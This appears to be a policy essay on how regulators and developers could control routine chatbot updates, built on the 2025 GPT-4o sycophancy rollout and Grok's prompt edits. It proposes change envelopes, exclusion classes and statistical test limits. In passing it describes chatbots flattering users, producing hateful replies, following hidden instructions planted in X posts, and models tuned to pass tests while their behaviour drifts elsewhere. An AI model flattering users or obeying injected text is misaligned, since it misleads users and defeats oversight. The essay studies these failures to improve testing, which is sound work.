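The letter does not oblige anyone to follow these requests. Its legal force comes from the laws it cites, such as those against encouraging a crime or giving mental health advice without a licence. These laws may apply to a chatbot's output whether it resulted from retraining, a prompt edit or a programming error. They give a company a reason to test its updates, but a court would normally consider them only after someone had complained of harm.

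### Why these rules miss routine updates

Lawmakers wrote much of this framework with dangerous new models in mind. Training a more capable model takes an enormous amount of computation, which makes computation a convenient early sign of danger. Adding one reward signal may take relatively little, and editing a prompt requires no training. The EU uses a similar measure in its Commission guidelines of July 2025, under which a company that modifies another's model generally counts as the provider of a new model if the modification took more than a third of the original training computation. The instructions that made Grok praise Hitler used no training computation, so they would fall below that threshold.

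Capability is an equally poor guide to these faults. A model can become more sycophantic without getting better at chemistry or hacking, and Grok could already write hateful text before July. The updates made the chatbots produce such answers more readily.

A report by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, discusses a more direct measure, the change in a model's behaviour after a modification, to help decide whether the law should treat it as a new model. A company could ask the old and new versions the same questions and compare the answers. This might have caught the April update if the questions had included personal problems as well as mathematics. It would have missed the July fault unless the company had tested the complete bot rather than the model alone.

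Several of the duties also depend on what the developer expects, which is a harder problem. The code's duty applies when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier risk assessment no longer holds, and the DSA's applies when a critical impact is likely. OpenAI thought it was shipping a subtle improvement, and xAI did not know it was changing the instructions. Companies therefore have the least reason to assess an update when they have overlooked its danger, which is when they most need to. A rule based on the type of change, such as any new reward signal or any edit to prompt assembly code, would apply whatever the developer expected.

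Lawmakers can also regulate what a system produces, as the Digital Omnibus does. From 2 December 2026, it bans the sale of AI systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate intimate images of people without their consent, unless reasonable safeguards are in place. Its preamble lists safe prompt design among the possible safeguards, so a company that removed a safety instruction from its system's prompt could break the law without training a new model. The ban does not require a check before each update, but a company would be unwise to skip one.

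The same regulation makes the AI Office the sole enforcer of the AI Act for most chatbots whose developer also made the underlying model, and for AI systems built into very large platforms. The Office can order a company to preserve documents and explain its systems. Such powers could have settled many of the open questions about Grok's July inputs. But the Office can use them only to enforce the Act's duties, few of which concern a chatbot's manner or opinions.

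### Should the law cover tone and opinion?

There are good reasons for that gap. Choosing how a chatbot talks about politics is like choosing a newspaper's editorial line. If a regulator had to approve each change, the government would gain influence over what millions of people read about it. In July 2025, a Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's content after the chatbot insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Some of those replies were vulgar abuse, but the same power can be used to block criticism of him.

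In the preamble to the Omnibus, EU lawmakers acknowledge that even the ban on non-consensual intimate images interferes with free expression, and they justify it partly by its narrow scope. It covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented. Nobody could define flattery or political bias so precisely. The New York Times found that xAI's edits had moved some of Grok's answers to the right and others to the left, and a regulator would have had to decide which of these shifts were faults.

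Advance checks also delay repairs. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt two days after finishing the April release. If that change had first needed a full two-week risk assessment, users would have kept the flattering version for much longer, or OpenAI would have had to wait for the rollback. Companies might also respond to slow reviews by holding small changes and releasing them together, which would make faults harder to trace, as they were in the April bundle.

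These objections apply most strongly to a regulator that approves answers, and much less to rules about procedure. A rule that a second person must approve every prompt edit could have stopped xAI's February edit without any official deciding whether Musk and Trump spread misinformation. A law could also require OpenAI to test each update against its own Model Spec, which already included guidance against sycophancy, and to keep the results for inspectors. The law could let a company make urgent repairs first and finish the tests within days.

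Procedural rules would not prevent everything that alarmed people about Grok. If Musk wanted a chatbot that distrusted the media, and his staff tested and approved the necessary edits, the rules would allow it. Lawmakers would have to accept this if they let developers decide which opinions their chatbots express. A company could also set itself a weak standard and pass every test. Lawmakers could address that by requiring tests for a few serious harms, whatever the company's own standard. Encouraging a user with signs of psychosis to stop taking medication is an obvious candidate, since a doctor can judge that advice without taking a political side.

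## Which classes of update would a change envelope have had to exclude?

Neither OpenAI nor xAI had a change envelope in 2025, so any list of what one would have excluded is a reconstruction. The draft envelope and six classes below are based mainly on the two companies' own postmortems, and their structure comes from the FDA's change control plan. Sorting changes by component draws heavily on *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), which argues that developers should log and disclose every change to a deployed system prompt, retrieval system or similar part. Exclusion goes further than disclosure because an excluded change cannot ship until it passes a full review.

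A regulator, an outside auditor or a separate team inside the company could approve a change envelope. *Update Opacity* (2026) treats the AI Act's rules on modified systems as a template that developers can adopt voluntarily for any AI system, and developers can use the FDA's plan in the same way.

### A draft envelope

A short envelope for a general chatbot, in the three parts of the FDA's plan, might read as follows.

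1. *Description of modifications.* Without a new full review, the developer may retrain the model on new examples of tasks it already performs, using the same reward signals at the same weights. It may correct dates, links, product names and spelling in the system prompt. It may change the prompt assembly code if the model still receives exactly the same text. It may return to a named earlier version that has passed every current test.
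2. *Modification protocol.* The developer tests the complete product, as users will receive it, against limits fixed in advance. It compares each new version with both the last release and the version that the reviewer originally approved. Two people sign off the release, and a change that fails any test does not ship.
3. *Impact assessment.* For each change, the developer lists the behaviours it could affect, including those it is not meant to alter, and names a test for each. The developer then assesses the combined effect of everything it has changed since the original approval.

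None of the 2025 changes fits the first part. The April update to GPT-4o added a reward signal and altered memory. The February, May and deliberate early July edits to Grok's prompt did much more than correct a date. The code update of 7 July changed the text that Grok received.

That result proves little, because anyone who writes an envelope after a failure will exclude that failure. More informative questions are whether a developer could have written each exclusion beforehand and how much harmless work it would have delayed. Although the draft already limits changes to four permitted kinds, explicit exclusions matter when a developer asks to add to that list, as most developers soon would.

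### Six candidate exclusions

The **approval rewards** class covers any new reward signal based on users' reactions, such as clicks, hearts or return visits, and any change that gives such signals a larger share of the total reward. The share matters more than the weight because it can rise while the weight stays the same. If approval has a weight of 0.2 and the other signals total 0.8, cutting that total to 0.6 raises approval's share from 20% to 25%.

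The April update clearly belongs here. OpenAI could have written the exclusion well before then, since Sharma and colleagues had linked human preferences to sycophancy in 2023, and Williams and colleagues had trained a manipulative model on simulated thumbs-up clicks in 2024. The exclusion would delay some useful work. A developer who wanted to use thumbs-down clicks only to find answers in the wrong language or code that does not run would also have to wait for a full review.

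Defining approval rewards by where the signal comes from would also miss grading instructions that reward "supportiveness", which can favour agreement without using any user data. To catch these, the developer could test every new signal on a few hundred pairs of replies, each with one honest and one flattering reply, and treat the signal as an approval reward if it usually scores the flattering reply higher.

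**Bundles tested only separately.** This class covers releases that combine changes the developer has never tested together. Excluding it would probably not have stopped the April GPT-4o update, because OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch, though without a test for sycophancy.

The rule is still worth having, and the FDA's 2024 guidance had already recommended it for medical devices. But it is hard to decide how many combinations of changes to test. Ten changes can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations (2¹⁰), and nobody will retrain a model that often. Testing the full bundle and ten versions that each leave out one change requires only 11 models, and it shows which change to remove if the bundle fails. Even this testing would delay releases that only combine small, unrelated fixes.

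**Memory and personalisation** updates change what the system stores about a user, when it gives that information to the model, and how prominently. Part of the April update belongs to this class, although good evidence that memory increases sycophancy came only a year later.

A developer could still have justified the exclusion in 2025, because a test on a few accounts is weak evidence of how an update will affect millions of people with different histories. The FDA had already asked makers of devices that adapt to particular patients or hospitals to explain which local conditions justify a different change. The exclusion would delay ordinary repairs, such as fixing a bug that keeps a deleted memory in use. A narrower version could exempt changes that only let users see or delete what the system has stored, provided deletion works as intended.

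**Stance and tone edits** are prompt edits that tell the model what to say, or which sources to use, about a named person or a political topic. The class also includes edits that weaken a limit on tone or content, or that tell the model to copy the user's tone. It covers the February instruction about Musk and Trump, the May edit as xAI described it, and the July permission to make politically incorrect claims. xAI would have needed only a little foresight to write this exclusion before February, since its chatbot answered questions about its own owner, and by May it had the February instruction as an example.

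How much this exclusion would burden developers depends on how they edit their prompts. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) compared 12 dated versions of the prompt published for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and found that an average of 1,319 words changed from one to the next, counting additions and deletions. A revision of that size is likely to touch on tone or politics somewhere, so one sensitive line could delay about a thousand words of harmless changes. The developer could ship the harmless lines first, but would then have to check that they work with the old wording of the rest.

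The exclusion would also slow some repairs. In July 2025, xAI added an instruction about Musk's stated beliefs that was intended to make Grok more independent of him. The exclusion would still have covered it, because it names a person and restricts which views the model may rely on. A change envelope would need an emergency route for such edits, with a second approver and a full review soon afterwards.

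A change envelope would have had to exclude changes to **prompt assembly and retrieval**, meaning any edit to the code or settings that decide which text reaches the model, in what order, and from which sources. The 7 July update belongs to this class, whatever the programmer expected it to do. xAI had reason to know that the surrounding text mattered, because Willison had reported in February that a post on X could give Grok hidden instructions.

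Taken literally, the exclusion would delay every speed improvement and bug fix in that code. The draft avoids most of this delay by permitting changes that leave the assembled text identical. The developer checks this by comparing the old and new texts for a set of stored requests, and a larger set is more likely to reveal a rare fault. If a fault affects one request in 1,000, replaying 100 requests has about a 10% chance of including it, while replaying 3,000 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰).

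This comparison covers the rules for retrieval but not the material retrieved, such as the web text that led Grok 4 to give its surname as "MechaHitler", and only monitoring can deal with that material.

**Untested behaviour.** The broadest class is changes that could affect a behaviour the developer has no test for. It follows from the FDA's recommendation that a manufacturer link each modification to a specific evaluation and also check specifications the modification might affect unintentionally. In practice, the developer fills in a table with one row per behaviour and excludes the change from the envelope if any row has no test.

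For the April update, OpenAI could have taken the table's rows from its Model Spec, but it would have had no test to enter beside sycophancy. For the July update, the table would have needed a row for hateful replies. xAI's description of its testing suggests that the company had a relevant test but may not have run it on a code change.

Retraining can alter any behaviour, so an unlimited list would exclude every new model forever. The developer therefore has to limit the list, for instance to the behaviours in its published rules, those behind past incidents, and a few serious harms chosen by the reviewer. Excluding this class delays the most work at first, because no retrained model can ship under the envelope until the tests exist, but it also gives the developer a reason to write those tests. The FDA writes that "more comprehensive testing can potentially support a broader set of proposed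 modifications".

| Class | 2025 change it covers | Could a developer have written it beforehand? | Harmless work it delays | Enough to stop the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rewards | GPT-4o, April | Yes, research had shown the risk | Using clicks to find broken answers | Only with a test for flattery |
| Bundles tested only separately | None clearly | Yes, the FDA recommended combined tests | Collections of small fixes | No |
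| Memory and personalisation | GPT-4o, April, in part | Yes, on general grounds | Fixes to storage and deletion | Unlikely |
| Stance and tone edits | Grok, February, May and 4 to 6 July | Yes, most easily after February | Large prompt revisions and some repairs | Not in February or May, when staff skipped review |
| Prompt assembly and retrieval | Grok, 7 July | Yes | Code fixes that alter the assembled text | Probably, if someone compared the texts |
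| Untested behaviour | GPT-4o, April, and perhaps Grok, 7 July | Yes, with a list from the company's own rules | Retraining until the tests exist | Probably for GPT-4o, if the limit was strict |

The rules on prompt assembly and untested behaviour matter most. Excluding approval rewards is also useful because it does not depend on anyone having thought of the right test. The rule on bundles belongs in the protocol, where it applies to every release, rather than in the list of exclusions.

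Testing the six classes against faults they were not designed for gives a fairer picture of their coverage. Anthropic's bug in Claude Code, which kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, changed the text the model received, so the rule on prompt assembly covers it. A replay would have found the bug only if the stored requests included sessions that had been idle for an hour. The lower default for how long the model reasons falls outside that rule, but Abraham and Bucknall's list of components includes such settings, and a developer could add them. Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short set no political stance and had passed weeks of testing. OpenAI's reward for a nerdy style was not based on user approval, and nobody would have thought to test for mentions of goblins. The six classes therefore clearly cover one of these four changes, and would cover a second after a small amendment.

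### What exclusion cannot do

Excluding a class of update from the envelope sends those changes to full review. It does not stop someone who skips review, as the employees who edited Grok's prompt in February and May did. Preventing those edits required access control that blocks any prompt a second person has not approved. One person could still be allowed to restore the last approved prompt, which has already been reviewed, so the control need not delay an emergency rollback.

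Access control would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI's staff had the authority to release it and followed the company's process. It also would not have been enough to stop the 7 July change to Grok, because a second programmer could have approved the code without noticing what it added to the prompt.

Exclusion also helps only if the full review can catch faults that the shorter one misses. If an envelope had sent the April update to the frontier-risk tests and red teaming that OpenAI reserved for its most capable models, the update might well have passed, because the fault lay in how the model treated ordinary users who wanted advice. An envelope should therefore state what the full review of each excluded class must contain. For approval rewards, the review would include a set of personal questions, with the model's answers graded by people whom it is not flattering.

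A reviewer outside the company would also struggle to tell whether a change had stayed inside the envelope. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that none let outsiders verify that the model they are using is the one described in its safety evaluation. Of the seven that also ran a chatbot, none disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using. Such checks are technically feasible. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so anyone who notes the code can later confirm that they are using the same version.

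### If no launch is small, is the envelope empty?

OpenAI concluded from the April episode that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". If that is right, no update would qualify for an envelope meant for small changes, and every edit would need a full review. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which concerns AI systems that US government agencies use to make decisions, rejects that outcome, arguing that full process for every minor adjustment "would freeze AI deployment".

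Good evidence supports the objection for retraining. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) trained models to change their answers in one declared area, then checked for changes elsewhere using multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven areas. When an update had a narrow purpose, such as better answers to medical questions, only about 7% to 36% of the changed answers were inside the declared area. Overall scores often hid the changes outside it. One medical update raised accuracy outside medicine by 1.1 percentage points, while 7.7% of the answers there switched between right and wrong.

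One update was meant to make a model classify science and technology news as business. It succeeded with about 83% of such articles, but it also changed between 16% and 33% of answers to questions unrelated to news classification. "Business" was always option C in the training examples, and more than 80% of the unintended changes were switches to C, so the model had partly learned to prefer that letter. Shuffling the options during training reduced the unintended changes to 8% in one model and 11% in another.

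Usama and Qadir also contained such effects by penalising the model during training for departing from its old answers on a sample of ordinary questions. Most updates trained this way passed a test showing, with high confidence, that fewer than 5% of answers outside the declared area had changed. After four successive updates, 4% to 6% of those answers differed from the original model's, compared with 19% to 41% without the penalty.

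The method did not carry over to open conversation, which is most of what people do with ChatGPT and Grok. Running an unchanged model on batches of requests of different sizes altered the substance of 11% of replies in one model and 21% in another, because tiny rounding differences grow as a reply gets longer. No update could pass a 5% limit when even an unchanged model exceeds it. The permission to retrain is therefore the weakest clause in the draft envelope. At present, a cautious reviewer would remove it or allow it only with strict limits on particular behaviours.

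Other changes have effects that a developer can bound in advance. If new code gives the model exactly the same text as before, the change does not affect the model's answers. A corrected link in a prompt is nearly as safe. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) extends this idea to the software and instructions around a model in credit decisions. Its system can make only edits that come from a fixed set and pass a fixed acceptance rule, so before deploying the first version, a company can document every version the system could reach.

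A chatbot developer could do something similar with parts of its prompt. If it writes five greetings, four instructions on length and three on formatting, it can test all 60 possible prompts (5 × 4 × 3) once and then switch between them freely. It could not do this with instructions that staff write from scratch. The resulting envelope is small, but it covers the routine edits for which a full review would be most wasteful.

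Sending the rest to full review need not halt product updates either. If each major GPT-4o update had waited two more weeks, users would have received the same number of updates slightly later.

### Should classes follow the part edited or the change in behaviour?

Five of the six classes are defined by what a developer edits or combines, and a critic could say this is the wrong criterion. One new line in a prompt may do nothing, while another of the same length makes a chatbot praise Hitler. Usama and Qadir found that even a description of an update's purpose was a poor guide to its effects. They had a model judge whether each question fell within the subject of an update and used its answers to predict which decisions outside the declared area would change, but the predictions were about as accurate as chance.

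Several proposals therefore define the important changes by their results. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* would require extra process when an update moves measured outcomes by more than a preset threshold. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) applies the idea to companies that build products on someone else's model. They would write explicit rules for how the model must behave in their product, attach a measurable threshold to each, and adopt the provider's update only if it met those thresholds.

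Outsiders can also observe behaviour without knowing what the developer edited. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* attributes the sudden shift in Grok's web answers in autumn 2025 to a hidden configuration change. The main public hint was a post that Musk shared on 7 November, which cited internal sources about an update to Grok's prompts. Repeated questions on the public website revealed the shift, but a rule that depended on xAI reporting what it had edited would have missed it.

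A class based on measured behaviour cannot replace the others, however, because somebody has to decide to measure that behaviour. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, so it could not have seen an increase cross any threshold. Developers can use a class based on the edited part to decide which tests to run and when, then use a limit on behaviour to decide whether the change may ship.

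Abraham and Bucknall similarly combine the two in a proposal that requires disclosure when a component is edited, updated documentation when behaviour drifts measurably, and a full new evaluation when capability or what the model refuses shifts substantially. They also point out that developers may tune a model to the tests while its behaviour drifts elsewhere. They suggest changing the test questions regularly and giving qualified outsiders questions the developer has not seen, though they do not expect this to solve the problem entirely.

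A short training run can help a developer choose which tests to use. Usama and Qadir trained a pilot version of each update for a quarter of the training steps and looked at which answers it changed. In most cases, this predicted the effects of the full update well. If OpenAI had briefly trained a model with the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal and read a few hundred of its replies to personal questions, it might have seen what to test for.

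### A worked limit on sycophancy

Suppose a developer has a set of personal questions that invite undeserved praise or agreement. Graders find that the originally approved model gives a sycophantic reply 10% of the time. The envelope permits a rise of three percentage points, to a limit of 13%. The developer then retrains the model, and the true rate, which the developer does not know, rises to 15%. The numbers are invented.

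The developer might simply run the questions and release the model if no more than 13% of the replies are sycophantic. With 200 questions, that means at most 26 bad replies. The expected number is 30, but chance makes the result vary. The typical variation in the measured rate is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

where p is the true rate and n is the number of questions. The limit lies only two points below the true rate, so the model passes about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 questions the variation falls to 1.1 points, and the model passes about 4% of the time.

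A stricter rule requires the developer to show that the updated model's true rate of bad replies is below 13%. The developer may release the model only if one with a true rate of 13% would have at most a 5% chance of giving so few bad replies. With 1,000 questions, that means at most 112 bad replies rather than 130.

| Questions | Rule | Most bad replies allowed | Chance that the worse model (15%) passes | Chance that an unchanged model (10%) fails |
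|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Measured rate at or below 13% | 26 | 25% | 7% |
| 1,000 | Measured rate at or below 13% | 130 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 200 | Strong evidence that the true rate is below 13% | 17 | 0.4% | 72% |
| 1,000 | Strong evidence that the true rate is below 13% | 112 | Under 0.1% | 10% |

Under the simple rule, a developer with a small test is more likely to release a bad model. Under the stricter rule, that developer is more likely to send a harmless model to full review, and so has a reason to run a larger test. The stricter rule therefore suits an envelope better.

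Larger tests matter more when the envelope covers many behaviours. If a developer applies the stricter rule to 20 independent behaviours with 1,000 questions each, an unchanged model passes all 20 tests about one time in eight. With 2,000 questions each, it passes them all nearly nine times in ten.

The developer must also decide in advance how many questions to ask. If it checks the result repeatedly and stops as soon as the model passes, the model is more likely to pass by chance. Usama and Qadir simulated a team that recalculated an ordinary 95% confidence bound after every five samples. The team wrongly approved 33% of the updates whose true rate of change was exactly at the limit, when it meant to approve no more than 5%. Statistical methods designed for continuous checking avoid this error but usually need more samples.

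An average can still hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 questions come from people with signs of psychosis, and the model's failures on those questions rise from 2 to 20. If nothing else changes, the overall failure rate rises from 10% to 11.8%, which is within the permitted margin. Usama and Qadir saw a similar effect when they taught a model false facts. One version changed only 5% of all answers outside the declared area, but about 90% of the answers there to questions closely related to the edited facts.

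The envelope therefore needs a separate, stricter limit for such users. To be 95% confident that the model fails them less than 2% of the time, the developer needs to test it on at least 149 suitable questions with no failures. A model that failed 2% of the time would still pass all 149 about 5% of the time (0.98¹⁴⁹).
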